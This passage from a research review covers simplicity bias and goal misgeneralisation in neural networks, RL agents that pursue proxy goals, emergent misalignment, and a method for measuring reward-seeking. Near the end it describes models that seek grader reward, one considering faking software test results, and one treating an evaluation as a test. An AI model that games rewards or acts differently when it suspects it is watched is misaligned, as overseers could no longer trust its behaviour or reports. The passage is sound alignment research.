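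They trained small multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain feed-forward networks, on datasets of many sizes. They used the same kind of shuffling test as Shah and colleagues, and defined the observed switching point as the dataset size at which shuffling one clue began to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the other. Across different noise levels and bank sizes, the observed and predicted switching points correlated at 0.976. The networks switched to the digit at smaller dataset sizes when colour was less reliable, and switched away from the digit at larger dataset sizes when the watermark banks were larger.

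The correlation alone is weak evidence of how strong the simplicity bias is. If b were 0.1, networks would switch at roughly a tenth of the predicted dataset sizes, and the correlation could still be nearly perfect. But the switching points were also close to the predicted values, which suggests b is near 1 for these networks when complexity is measured by code length.

The digit rule is the robust one, since it still works if the mix of environments changes. It wins only at dataset sizes between

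N_min = (L_digit − L_colour) / (ε_colour − ε_digit)

and

N_max = (L_watermark − L_digit) / (ε_digit − ε_watermark).

With fewer examples than N_min the network sorts by colour, and with more than N_max it uses the watermark. Marty and colleagues tested the two limits in separate contests. In a single task, the range between them could be empty. Suppose that colour is right 75% of the time and the digit 85%, and that the digit rule is 1,000 bits longer than the colour rule. N_min is then about 5,000. Unless the watermark rule is at least 3,000 bits longer than the digit rule, N_max is smaller than N_min, and the digit rule does not win at any dataset size. (This ignores rules that combine the digit with colour.)

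The upper limit matters for AI safety because human labels contain mistakes. In the earlier example of an agent learning to judge code from an engineer's labels, the engineer may mislabel code with subtle bugs. Predicting the engineer's judgment then fits the labels better than judging whether the code is correct. If predicting the engineer is also the more complex rule, a network might learn to judge correctness when it has little data and to predict the engineer when it has plenty. Collecting more labels of the same quality would then make the network more likely to learn the unintended rule.

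These results are good evidence that complexity trades off against predictivity, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. A simpler hypothesis is that a network uses whichever clue would give it the lower loss at the current dataset size. Suppose that networks using the digit do no better than chance until they have 1,000 examples, and then read it perfectly. The simpler hypothesis then predicts a switch from colour to digit at 1,000 examples, while the description-length formula predicts one at about 1,230. Marty and colleagues trained only three networks at each dataset size above 500, so a difference this small would be hard to detect. Their networks also partly used both clues near the thresholds, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch.

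Other work suggests that networks can favour a feature more than the trade-off would justify. Hermann and colleagues found that networks can favour a more available feature over a more predictive one, and that standard vision networks rely on incidental features of natural images more than is statistically justified. Their theory implies that this bias is unavoidable in a ReLU network with one hidden layer but absent from a linear network. Code length measured from training probably captures part of this effect, since networks should need fewer examples to learn a more available feature.

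### Complex parities in transformers and MLPs

Paren compared transformers with MLPs on parity rules of different lengths and predictivities. In the most direct test, the input contained two rules. One had 8 bits and was right 85% of the time, while the other had 6 to 12 bits and was right 50% to 100% of the time. With 80,000 or more training examples, both architectures used the better predictor in every case, even when it was longer.

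The amount of data they needed is unrelated to the length of the rules' shortest descriptions. Specifying which positions count takes 6.1 bits for an 8-bit parity and 9.9 bits for a 12-bit one. If the 12-bit rule is always right, it saves 0.61 bits per example, and the threshold formula gives about six examples. But six yes-or-no labels are too few to identify one of the 924 possible 12-bit rules. The formula is useful only with a measure of complexity that reflects how hard a rule is for the network to learn.

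MLPs were better than transformers at learning long, highly predictive rules, especially as the dataset grew. In 10,000 training steps, they reliably learned a 16-bit parity from 8,000 examples and a 22-bit parity from 80,000. When the rule was noisy, MLPs often memorised the training set instead, while transformers coped better.

A large enough difference in fit can also overcome a bias towards complexity. Peters and colleagues trained transformers on a majority rule over four bits, with so much noise in the inputs that a much less sensitive rule predicted the labels far better. The transformers usually failed to learn the majority rule even with a penalty on low sensitivity, although the same penalty had worked when the two rules were almost equally accurate.

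Paren also gave networks one perfect rule alongside five weak ones, each right 60% of the time. A majority vote of the weak rules would be right 68% of the time. With 8,000 examples, both architectures fitted the training data almost perfectly but struggled to use the perfect rule once it had 10 or more bits. Simplicity bias doesn't seem to explain this, because networks could still learn a perfect rule of up to 12 bits when the weak rules were at their simplest, with only two bits each. Longer weak rules add more random bits to the input, which may make individual examples easier to memorise and the relevant bits harder to find. When every training example was new, which rules out memorising, the MLPs improved and the transformers often got worse.

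In the hardest task, the five rules ranged from a 4-bit parity that was right 60% of the time to a 12-bit one that was always right. With 8,000 examples, a small transformer reached almost 78% accuracy, close to what the 8-bit rule alone would give and far higher than any MLP reached. With much more data, the MLPs did better, while the transformers never fully fitted the training set.

Because the model sizes were unmatched, it is hard to say how much of the difference is due to architecture. The transformers were larger, but that probably doesn't explain their trouble with long rules, since widening either kind of network generally helped it learn longer ones. An MLP with about 2,000 parameters learned an 18-bit parity from fresh examples, while a transformer with about 40,000 struggled with an 8-bit one. Architecture may explain less of the transformers' tolerance of noise, because only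 the transformers had weight decay and dropout, which can both discourage memorising.

### When more examples lowered accuracy

In the description-length account, extra examples can only strengthen the case for a rule that predicts them all. Yet, as mentioned earlier, Paren's transformers sometimes did worse with more of them. These are the results for a noiseless 16-bit parity:

| Distinct training examples | Training accuracy, 10,000 steps | Test accuracy, 10,000 steps | Test accuracy, steps proportional to examples |
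|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.7% | 90.2% | 89.6% |
| 8,000 | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 24,000 | 97.7% | 99.6% | 100% |
| 80,000 | 68.4% | 73.6% | 100% |
| New examples at every step | 50.0% | 50.1% | – |

In 10,000 steps, a network trains on each example about 320 times when there are 8,000 examples, but only 32 times when there are 80,000. In the last column, the number of passes is held at 320.

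The result does not contradict the description-length account, because the networks that failed had not fitted their training data. At the end of training, the transformer that received new examples at every step still did no better than guessing, with a loss of one bit per label, although a rule of less than 14 bits would have predicted every label. A trade-off between length and fit would have favored that rule, but the network had not found it in the time allowed. With ten times as many steps, the transformer trained on 80,000 examples learned the 16-bit rule perfectly. It also learned an 18-bit rule for which 24,000 examples had not been enough.

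Paren likewise attributes the effect to the speed of optimization, but argues that some of it persists when the number of steps grows with the dataset. On a 22-bit parity, training accuracy was 90% with 24,000 examples and 77% with 240,000, despite ten times as many steps. This comparison is ambiguous because networks can raise their training accuracy by memorising, which is easier with fewer examples. Test accuracy instead rose from 60% to 70% with the larger dataset.

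Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, found that transformers trained for a fixed number of steps did better on three mathematical problems when training repeated a smaller set of examples. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Faster Training*, offer an explanation. Chance patterns are stronger in a small dataset, and they make the weights in a network's later layer grow faster early in training. These larger weights produce larger updates to the first layer, which has to pick out the relevant bits.

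In their most telling experiment, Liu and colleagues first trained networks on a small dataset with random labels, which contain no information about the rule. The networks then learned the true rule from the full dataset about as quickly as if they had started with a small, correctly labelled one. The researchers also shrank, and sometimes removed, the advantage of small datasets by adjusting the starting weights or learning rates of particular layers. None of these changes alters the length of the rule, so the results strongly support an explanation based on speed.

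Liu and colleagues found the effect in MLPs as well, whereas Paren's MLPs generally improved with more data. Liu and colleagues trained their MLPs with plain gradient descent, while Paren used Adam, so the contrast between Paren's two architectures may depend partly on training settings.

Optimization speed still affects measured complexity. Marty and colleagues trained each network until it stopped improving. If an experimenter instead stopped every transformer after 10,000 steps, the loss on a 16-bit parity would fall as the dataset grew to 8,000 examples, then rise again by 80,000. The prequential code length would keep growing, so the parity would seem more complex the more data the experimenter used. A measured gap in complexity therefore predicts which rule networks will learn only if the measurement and the experiment comparing the rules use similar training budgets.

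## Which goal do reinforcement-learning agents pursue when the reward cannot tell the goals apart?

Direct evidence about goals has to come from agents that act. The existing experiments on such agents did not vary goal complexity in graded steps, so they can't provide an estimate of b, the strength of the simplicity bias. They do show which goals agents acquire and which factors besides complexity affect the outcome.

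### CoinRun

CoinRun is a video game in which the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues always placed the coin at the right end during training, so running to the end and fetching the coin earned the same reward. After training, they moved the coin to random places. The agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding the obstacles.

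When 2% of the training levels (about 2,000 out of 100,000) had a randomly placed coin, agents became much more likely to fetch the coin, and larger shares increased this further. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with ten random seeds and a different training algorithm. After training with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of a level, their agents fetched coins from any part of the level.

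The two groups disagree slightly about how completely the original agents ignored the coin. In the replication, agents trained with the coin always at the end scored almost the same when the coin was invisible, so they seem to have collected it only by chance. Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

An agent that runs to the end of every level might be heading for the end wall or just moving right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and each time it went through and kept moving right. The network also has a second output, the critic, which predicts future reward and helps train the part that chooses moves. The critic's predictions peaked just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. In the same training run,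 the critic had learned to use the wall as a stand-in for the coin, while the part that chooses moves had learned to go right.

### Was moving right the simpler goal?

The CoinRun experiment did not test whether simplicity explains which goal the agents learned. Moving right sounds simpler than fetching a coin, and Langosco and colleagues remark that it appears to be easier for the agent to learn, but this interpretation came after the result. They did not measure the complexity of either goal or compare pairs of goals with different gaps in complexity. If the agents had gone for the coin, one could have argued just as well that the coin was the simpler goal, because it is a single object that always looks the same, while the end of a level is not an object.

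Other differences between the goals could also explain the result. An agent has to move right to reach the coin, so it will probably learn to move right first. The coin fills only a small part of the screen, which may make it less available to the network. Moving right also requires a simpler policy, because the agent doesn't have to look for anything.

In Keys and Chests, another of their environments, the agent picks up keys and uses them to open chests, and only opening a chest earns reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it even tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen that showed what it was carrying. Collecting keys isn't obviously a simpler goal than opening chests.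 Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents may have learned to collect keys because they achieve that goal more often.

### How rare can the counterexamples be?

Langosco and colleagues tested no shares of counterexamples between zero and 2%, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested shares as low as 0.001% in three gridworlds. In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese is in the top-left corner of most training mazes, so reaching the corner is a stand-in for reaching the cheese. In Cheese on a Dish, described earlier, the stand-in is reaching the dish. Their version of Keys and Chests has 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary training mazes, and 10 keys and 3 chests in the mazes that distinguish the goals.

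Abdel Sadek and colleagues first used standard training, which draws mazes at random from a fixed mixture. Agents pursued the stand-in unless distinguishing mazes made up at least about 10% of training in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. The two cheese environments have the same intended goal, so the difference might mean that agents favour a fixed corner more strongly than a dish. This would fit a bias towards simple policies, since an agent can head for a corner without looking for anything. But the environments also differ in where the cheese appears during training. It mostly stays put in Cheese in the Corner and moves around in Cheese on a Dish. The researchers also did not measure complexity.

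The thresholds fit poorly with the description-length account. On that account, a fixed share of counterexamples provides more evidence as training continues, so agents should eventually learn the intended goal, however small the share. The theory of Elliott and colleagues implies the same. Yet training for much longer made agents only slightly more robust in Cheese on a Dish, even though standard training kept drawing new mazes. The share of counterexamples may matter more than their total number, perhaps because rare mazes have little influence on any one update. However, the longer runs covered only one environment, and even longer runs might have given a different result.

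Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing the training mazes by regret. Let V*(θ) be the best achievable reward in maze θ and V(π, θ) the reward that policy π achieves there. Training then aims for

min over π of { max over θ of [ V*(θ) − V(π, θ) ] }.

This objective, called minimax regret, rules out goal misgeneralization. If the agent can see the whole maze, some policy is optimal in every maze, so the best possible value of the objective is zero. A policy within ε of that value has a regret of at most ε in every maze, and therefore in any mixture of mazes it might meet later. An agent with the wrong goal would have high regret in a distinguishing maze, even if such mazes were extremely rare in the original mixture.

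Real training can only approximate this. A second program, the adversary, looks for mazes in which the agent's regret seems high and gives the agent more of them. In Cheese in the Corner, every method of this kind prevented goal misgeneralization when 1% of the original mazes distinguished the goals. The most capable method could also edit mazes and used the exact value of the best achievable reward. It remained robust in all three environments at every tested share of distinguishing mazes above zero, down to one in 100,000.

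The same maze-editing method did worse than standard training in Keys and Chests when the adversary had to estimate the best reward from the agent's past results. High rewards rarely occur by chance in mazes with few chests, so the adversary can easily underestimate how far the agent falls short of the best reward there. When the original mixture had no mazes that distinguished the goals, the method worked only if its edits could create some.

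These methods make the training data less ambiguous without changing the network's inductive bias. They also depend on the reward being correct in the rare mazes, where designers are most likely to have overlooked something.

### Chopping trees

In the tree-chopping gridworld of Shah and colleagues, the ambiguity comes from the agent's lack of skill. The agent earns 1 for each tree it chops on a 10 by 10 grid that starts with ten trees. The chance of a new tree appearing falls as fewer are left standing, from about 22% with five trees to 9% with one and one in a million with none. The world never resets, and the agent keeps learning as it acts.

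At first the agent moves at random and rarely chops anything, so there are usually ten trees. Any improvement at chopping raises its reward. Its experience therefore fits goals ranging from chopping sustainably to chopping as fast as possible. As it gets better, it clears all the trees in most of its 256 copies of the world, and its reward stays near zero for a long time. It then learns to leave the last few trees alone, and eventually chops freely only when at least seven are standing. When Shah and colleagues set the chance of regrowth on an empty grid to zero, the trees never came back.

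Chopping as fast as possible may well be simpler than chopping sustainably, but this experiment did not vary complexity either. It does show that an agent that becomes more competent can bring about situations that distinguish the goals, and that an agent can give up an early goal once that goal starts to reduce its reward.

In another of their gridworlds, agents collected apples while monsters chased them, and could pick up shields that destroyed the monsters on contact. Some agents trained only in 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step tests, these agents kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, and collected fewer apples than agents trained on long episodes. They still collected some apples, so neither goal alone describes their behavior.

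### Several goals in one network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained in mazes where the cheese was always within the five-by-five region at the top right. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes with the cheese elsewhere, and it reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances, including the distance to the cheese from the square where the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner split, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese.

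Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time, so predicting from the distances removed a little over a third of that guess's errors. This is decent evidence that the goal the agent pursues depends on the situation. Straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after Mini and colleagues accounted for the number of steps needed to reach it, which suggests that the sight of nearby cheese attracts the agent. Over a dozen networks trained with other cheese regions gave mostly consistent results.

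Mini and colleagues also found evidence of the cheese goal inside the network. About halfway through it, 11 of 128 channels (grids of numbers laid out like the maze) track where the cheese is. The researchers replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. If the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the agent's most likely move changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% if the cheese was in the same place. Raising one of the 32,768 numbers at this stage could send the agent to some other parts of the maze, but not all.

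This agent seems to have learned something like "head for the top right, but go to the cheese if it is near". Simply going to the corner square would not have earned full reward in training, because the cheese was usually a few squares away. "Reach the cheese" would have earned full reward, and it is shorter to state than the policy the agent seems to have learned. This result does not fit easily with the idea that reward first eliminates every imperfect goal and simplicity then selects among the rest. The learned policy might still be the simpler one, however, since finding a route to distant cheese takes more computation than moving towards a corner.

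### Colour, shape and colour channels

In the yellow-line experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the agent chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials. Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced much of this preference to colour channels in a follow-up with more than 1,000 agents and over 10 million test episodes.

In the mazes described earlier, which had textured backgrounds, replacing the red line with a green one changed many agents' choices. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, tests with red and green lines gave much more similar results. They think the textures caused the earlier difference, because the textures are unevenly spread across the three channels.

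On a black background, a yellow line stands out equally in the red and green channels. When these agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, they split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. The experiment is close to the control recommended earlier, in which both goals are equally complex. In terms of pixel values, "bright in the red channel" and "bright in the green channel" are equally long descriptions, and both are shorter than "yellow", which needs a limit on all three channels. A simplicity bias would lead agents to detect the line by a single channel, and to use each channel about equally often. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek did not design the experiment to test this, so the explanation, like the one for CoinRun, was fitted to the results afterward.

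The agents in each group of 100 differed only in their random seed, but several competent agents trained on textured backgrounds had no preference between the gem and the red line. One agent trained on black backgrounds preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem. It may have learned to pursue the line's shape, with a weaker preference for green.

### Crosses, rings and red things

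Brown and Young studied a much wider range of goals. Their agents searched 8-by-8 mazes for an object of a particular colour and shape. Reaching it gave a reward of 1, and every other step gave a reward of −0.1. The object could have any of three colours (black, red or blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus sign or ring), which gives 12 possible goals.

They trained one agent on each of the 12 goals for 3 million steps. They then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps on each of the eight red or black objects, which produced 96 more agents. The main analysis uses these 108 agents. They also trained 190 agents with a second object in the maze that did not affect the reward, for a total of 298.

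The tests offered each agent two objects at a time, in 100 mazes per pair. With green and two new shapes added, there were 24 objects and 276 pairs. The preference scores described earlier correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of pairs left out of the fitting, even though nothing in training required an agent to choose consistently between objects it had never seen together. This figure excludes near-ties, in which the two choice frequencies differed by less than 10 percentage points.

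Shape generally outweighed colour, and crosses had the strongest influence. Black had the weakest, probably because the maze walls are also black, so colour does little to distinguish a black goal. Agents trained on black objects relied on shape instead.

This is the opposite of the usual result with the yellow line, and image resolution may partly explain why. Brown and Young drew each square with 16 by 16 pixels. In the original yellow-line experiment, the largest mazes had 25 squares on a side in an image 64 pixels wide, so any shape had to fit in a square about two and a half pixels wide. Resolution can't be the whole explanation, because most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line in the redrawn mazes, where shapes were visible.

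Agents also kept valuing goals from the first stage of training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds, though neither feature brought reward in the second stage. If the two training goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more, and valued the second goal's other feature much less than it otherwise would have. For instance, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

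### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young built a model that reproduces these effects from a description of each agent's training. It gives every object a value, which depends on its colour and shape, and assumes that training raises the value of the current goal until it reaches a fixed level. If φ marks the goal's colour and shape, w is a list of ten hidden numbers and v = φ · Sw is the goal's current value, a completed stage of training changes w to approximately

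w + [ (1/τ − v) / ‖Sᵀφ‖² ] Sᵀφ.

S is a table of fitted numbers that sets how strongly each feature responds to training and how training on one feature affects the others. The fixed level is 1/τ, where τ is also fitted. The change is proportional to the gap between that level and the goal's current value, so an agent that already values its new goal learns little more about it.

As a simplified example, suppose all features respond equally, start at zero and don't affect one another, and the fixed level is 1.4. Training on a red cross then adds 0.7 each to red and cross. If the agent has already trained on a red diamond, a red cross starts with a value of 0.7, so training adds only 0.35 to each of its features.

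| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.05 | 0.35 | 0.7 |

Diamonds keep their value through the second stage, red becomes stronger, and crosses gain less than they would without the first stage. Reversing the order changes the result, as it did for Brown and Young's agents when the two goals shared a feature. If the goals share no feature, as with a blue diamond and a red cross, every feature ends at 0.7 in either order. Brown and Young likewise found no strong effect of order in such cases.

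In 87.7% of clear cases, the model correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often, using 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents. Excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object brings in pairs that the agent seldom pursued, and accuracy falls to 79%. When fitted only to agents trained in one stage, the model predicted the choices of agents trained in two stages with about half the error of a uniform guess.

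The fitted numbers include an overall strength for each feature, which acts like a learning rate. For the seven features that appeared in the training goals, they are:

| Feature | Fitted strength |
|---|---|
| Cross | 8.9 |
| Ring | 6.1 |
| Plus sign | 6.1 |
| Blue | 4.8 |
| Red | 4.5 |
| Diamond | 3.5 |
| Black | 1.6 |

The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Description length in words does not fully explain this bias. "Seek crosses", "seek diamonds" and "seek red things" are about equally long in English, so if length alone determined which goal an agent learns, both agents should have been about as likely to generalise by colour as by shape.

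Another measure of complexity might explain this result, since a goal's complexity depends on the language used to describe it. Crosses may be easier than diamonds for this kind of network to detect, in which case the code length from a training run should be shorter for crosses. Brown and Young did not measure this. If the code length is shorter for crosses, agents could still have a strong bias towards simple goals, but people's intuitions about which goals are simple would be a poor guide to what agents learn.

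### Path dependence

Brown and Young conclude that the values of reinforcement-learning agents are path dependent. Path dependence is how much a trained model's behaviour depends on details of training, such as the random seed, the settings and the order of the tasks. Small changes in training can change how a highly path-dependent model behaves in new situations, and what it learns early shapes what it learns later. If path dependence is low, similar training runs produce similar models, and late training can replace whatever the model learned first.

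Strong path dependence would make it impossible to predict goals from complexity alone. A goal's complexity doesn't depend on the order in which an agent learns things, so the formula for the choice rate gives a single number for each pair of goals. If agents learned the simpler goal 90% of the time when trained on two sets of mazes in one order, and 30% of the time in the reverse order, no value of b could fit both results. To make a prediction, a researcher would have to work through training step by step to determine which features the network learns first and whether training would then still push it to learn others.

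Differences between seeds are less of a problem for a prior over goals, because it predicts the share of agents that will learn each goal, not what a particular agent will learn. It is therefore compatible with an even split between the red and green channels, and fails only if the shares themselves depend on the path training takes. Hubinger leaned only slightly towards low path dependence, and he analysed high and low path dependence as separate scenarios in his 2022 talk.

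Agents sometimes keep the goals they learn early and sometimes drop them. The gridworld agents of Elliott and colleagues abandoned their simple early policies in sharp transitions, and the tree-chopping agent stopped clearing the grid. In both cases, the early behaviour was reducing the agent's reward. A preference for blue diamonds, however, lasted through training in mazes that contained only a red cross, where it did not reduce reward. Early goals may persist mainly when later training does not reward the agent for dropping them, which is always the case when the later training data fit both the old goal and the new one.

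Brown and Young's full model was right in 87.7% of clear cases. A version that ignored everything before the last stage of an agent's training was right in 77.3%, and a version that included every stage but ignored their order was right in 87.1%. For these agents, then, what they had trained on mattered a good deal, but the order mattered very little on average.

That average probably understates the effect of order when two goals share exactly one feature, which is when reversing the order made a clear difference. Only 40 of the 96 agents that trained in two stages without a second object had such goals. Another 48 had goals with nothing in common, and 8 trained on the same object twice. Brown and Young used a single seed for each agent, so chance may also have affected individual agents' preferences. Chance has less effect on averages over many agents, so the evidence that shapes generally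 outweigh colours is stronger than the evidence from the agent trained on a red diamond.

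## What happens when the same test is applied to language models?

The agents in the last section started from random weights, so they did not represent coins or crosses before training rewarded them for reaching one. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples or with reinforcement learning. Before fine-tuning begins, the network already represents concepts such as honesty and exams, and it already tends to behave in some ways rather than others.

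### Complexity relative to a pretrained network

For such a model, the relevant complexity of a goal g is how much has to be added to the pretrained network M:

K(g | M) = min { length of p : p computes g when it can call on anything in M }.

Carlsmith's estimate of how much information it takes to point to an existing concept is a rough bound on this quantity. Prequential coding can measure something similar if Alice and Bob start with the same pretrained network instead of an untrained one. The code length then shows how much the network still has to learn from the labels.

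Pretraining can change which of two rules is simpler for a network to learn. Suppose, using hypothetical numbers, that an untrained network needs 5,000 bits to learn whether a sentence is polite and 300 bits to learn whether it has more than twelve words, while a pretrained network needs 30 and 100. An experimenter who measured complexity on untrained networks would then wrongly predict that the pretrained network learns the length rule.

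Pretraining also affects the term a in the earlier formula for the log odds, a + bd. This term covers everything besides complexity that favours one goal. For example, a network that has learned to imitate helpful answers may start fine-tuning with a tendency to help, however long a description of helpfulness would be.

### Grammatical rules and surface rules

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020). They fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, a language model pretrained to fill in missing words, to sort sentences into two classes. In the training sentences, a grammatical feature and a surface feature always agreed. For example, every sentence in one class might have a main verb ending in "-ing" and also contain the word "the", while the other class had neither. The test sentences had one feature without the other. The researchers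 paired each of four grammatical features with each of five surface features, and so tested 20 pairs.

The researchers pretrained their own models on between 1 million and 1 billion words and compared them with the released version of RoBERTa, which had seen about 30 billion. They also ran the control recommended earlier, in which only one feature predicts the label. Their models could learn the grammatical features after fairly little pretraining, but tended to follow the surface feature when both features fitted the data. Only the released RoBERTa favoured grammatical features with some regularity.

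A network can therefore have a concept and still not use it when another one also fits the training data. This complicates the idea that a goal adds almost no complexity once the network can represent it. Pretraining may have kept making the grammatical features easier to use long after the models could represent them, or it may have created a separate preference for grammar, since grammar is more useful than sentence length for predicting words. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations. RoBERTa is also tiny by current standards, so its 30 billion words of pretraining are a poor guide to how much a modern model would need.

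### A preference for simple explanations learned from data

Language models can also infer a pattern from examples in the prompt and apply it to a new case, without any change to their weights. This is called in-context learning. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) tested which pattern transformers apply when the examples fit both a simple one and a complex one (*In-Context Occam's Razor*).

The main test used Markov chains, which generate sequences of symbols at random. In a chain of order 1, the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current symbol. In a chain of order 3, they depend on the last three. Every order-1 chain is also an order-3 chain whose probabilities don't depend on the two older symbols, so an order-3 chain can fit any sequence that an order-1 chain generates.

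Deora and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences of 300 symbols, half from random order-1 Markov chains and half from random order-3 chains. When they tested it on sequences from new chains, its predictions matched the frequencies of pairs of symbols in the prompt for order-1 sequences, and the frequencies of runs of four for order-3 sequences. The transformer had learned to identify the order of the chain and didn't default to the more flexible order-3 explanation.

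In a second task, linear regression, the examples come closer to fitting both rules equally well. Each input is a list of d numbers, and its label is a weighted sum of either all d numbers or only the first half. If the true rule uses only the first half and the prompt contains at least d/2 but fewer than d examples, both kinds of rule can fit every example exactly, but they usually predict different labels for the next input. When d is 20, this happens with 10 to 19 examples. The transformer's predictions were clearly closer to those of the rule that uses only the first half.

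Deora and colleagues explain the results by assuming that the transformer approximates the best possible Bayesian predictor for its training data. For a long sequence X of T symbols from an alphabet of V, the probability of X under chains of order s is approximately given by

log P(X | s) ≈ (best fit of an order-s chain to X) − ½ V^s (V − 1) log T.

The last term is a penalty for complexity. With three symbols and a sequence of length T = 300, it is about 25 bits for order 1 and 222 bits for order 3, so the order-3 explanation must fit the sequence about 197 bits better to become the more probable one. On a true order-1 sequence, it fits better only because of chance patterns, and the penalty outweighs that gain. On a true order-3 sequence, the advantage in fit grows in proportion to T while the penalty grows only with its logarithm, so the order-3 explanation eventually becomes more probable.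 This is the same trade-off between complexity and fit as in the earlier experiments, but within a single prompt.

The formula treats order-1 and order-3 chains as equally likely beforehand, since the two were equally common in training. It penalises order-3 chains because they spread their probability over far more possible behaviours, which leaves less for any one of them. But the training data did favour simple chains in another way. Half of the training sequences came from order-1 chains, and an order-3 chain drawn at random will practically never behave like an order-1 chain, so a learner was right to expect simple chains.

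To test whether the training data caused the preference for the simpler explanation, Deora and colleagues trained other transformers on order-3 chains alone. Given an order-1 sequence, these transformers kept predicting from runs of four symbols. The regression task gave a similar result. Since the architecture and training method were the same, this is strong evidence that the preference came from the data. Training on orders 1 and 3 also did not teach a general method for finding the right order. When a transformer trained this way received an order-4 sequence, it used order-3 statistics, the most complex kind its training had required.

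The researchers also tested GPT-4, a pretrained model whose training data they didn't control. Each prompt listed strings of five to seven bits with labels. In the ambiguous prompts, the label always equalled both the first bit and the majority value of three other bits. On a final string where these rules disagreed, GPT-4's answers matched the first-bit rule. When the examples fitted only the majority rule, its answers agreed more with that rule, so it had some ability to use the harder rule. The test used 50 prompts for each condition, and the simple rule always concerned the first bit, so a habit of attending to the start of a string would produce the same result.

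A language model could therefore acquire a simplicity bias in at least two ways. Gradient descent may favour some settings of the weights, as in the small networks discussed earlier. The trained network may also favour simple explanations of its prompt, because such explanations were usually right in training. An agent that infers what its user wants from a prompt would depend on this second bias, which developers could change by changing the training data.

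### Narrow and general harmfulness

Fine-tuning data often fit both a narrow lesson and a general one. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on one kind of harmful answer, such as bad medical advice, also starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. If every training question is medical, the data fit "give harmful medical advice" and "give harmful advice" equally well. Soligo, Turner and colleagues investigated why models tend to learn the general version in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025).

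They first had to obtain a model that had learned the narrow one. They did this by adding a penalty for changing the model's answers on other topics, which kept the harmful behaviour within medicine. They could then compare the two solutions on the original medical data, using two measures:

- **Efficiency** is how low a solution's loss is for a given size of change to the network. A more efficient solution needs a smaller change to fit the data equally well.
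- **Stability** is how slowly the loss rises when random noise disturbs that change.

The general solution was both more efficient and more stable. Efficiency is close to the measure that Varma and colleagues used to predict when networks memorise, and an ordinary penalty on large weight changes would directly favour the more efficient solution. Stability is related to the suggestion that training tends to end in large regions of weight space, because a solution that still works when its weights are disturbed occupies a larger region.

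The general lesson is also shorter to state in English, since the narrow one adds a condition about medicine. But the result probably depends on pretraining. A model trained on text about villains, swindlers and bad advisers may already represent harmfulness in general, so that a small change along an existing direction affects its behaviour everywhere. A network without that concept would have to build the general solution from many separate examples, and it's not clear that this solution would still be simpler.

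### Reward-seeking and the intended goal

In reinforcement learning, a language model gets its reward from a grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the designers want, the goals "do what the designers want" and "do what the grader rewards" lead to the same behaviour. A model with the second goal is called a reward-seeker. Painting some doors blue would remove the ambiguity in the red-door maze, but more varied training tasks don't remove it here, because a reward-seeker that correctly predicts the grader does well on every new task too.

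Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, built a test to distinguish this pair. They changed what a model believes about its grader and measured whether its behaviour changed to match. They define a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards causally affect what it does. The definition covers both a model that values reward for its own sake and one that wants reward only to protect some other goal.

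Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, which means earning high reward through actions the designers did not intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives examples of each without the other. A game-playing agent that steers its boat in circles hacks its reward without having a concept of reward. A model that considers faking its software test results, decides that a grader would probably notice, and does the work properly is reward-seeking but not hacking.

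The simplest test would be to state the grader's preferences in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues avoided this because a capable model may recognise the statement as a test and act on what it thinks the evaluators want. In one of their transcripts, GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between grader and users as a test and wrote code in the style the users preferred. The researchers instead fine-tuned the model on synthetic documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, that treat a false claim as established fact.

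1. Choose two interchangeable behaviours, for example two ways of building a list in the programming language Python: a compact "list comprehension" or an explicit loop.
2. Write documents that describe a grader rewarding comprehensions and users preferring loops. Write a matching set with the two preferences swapped.
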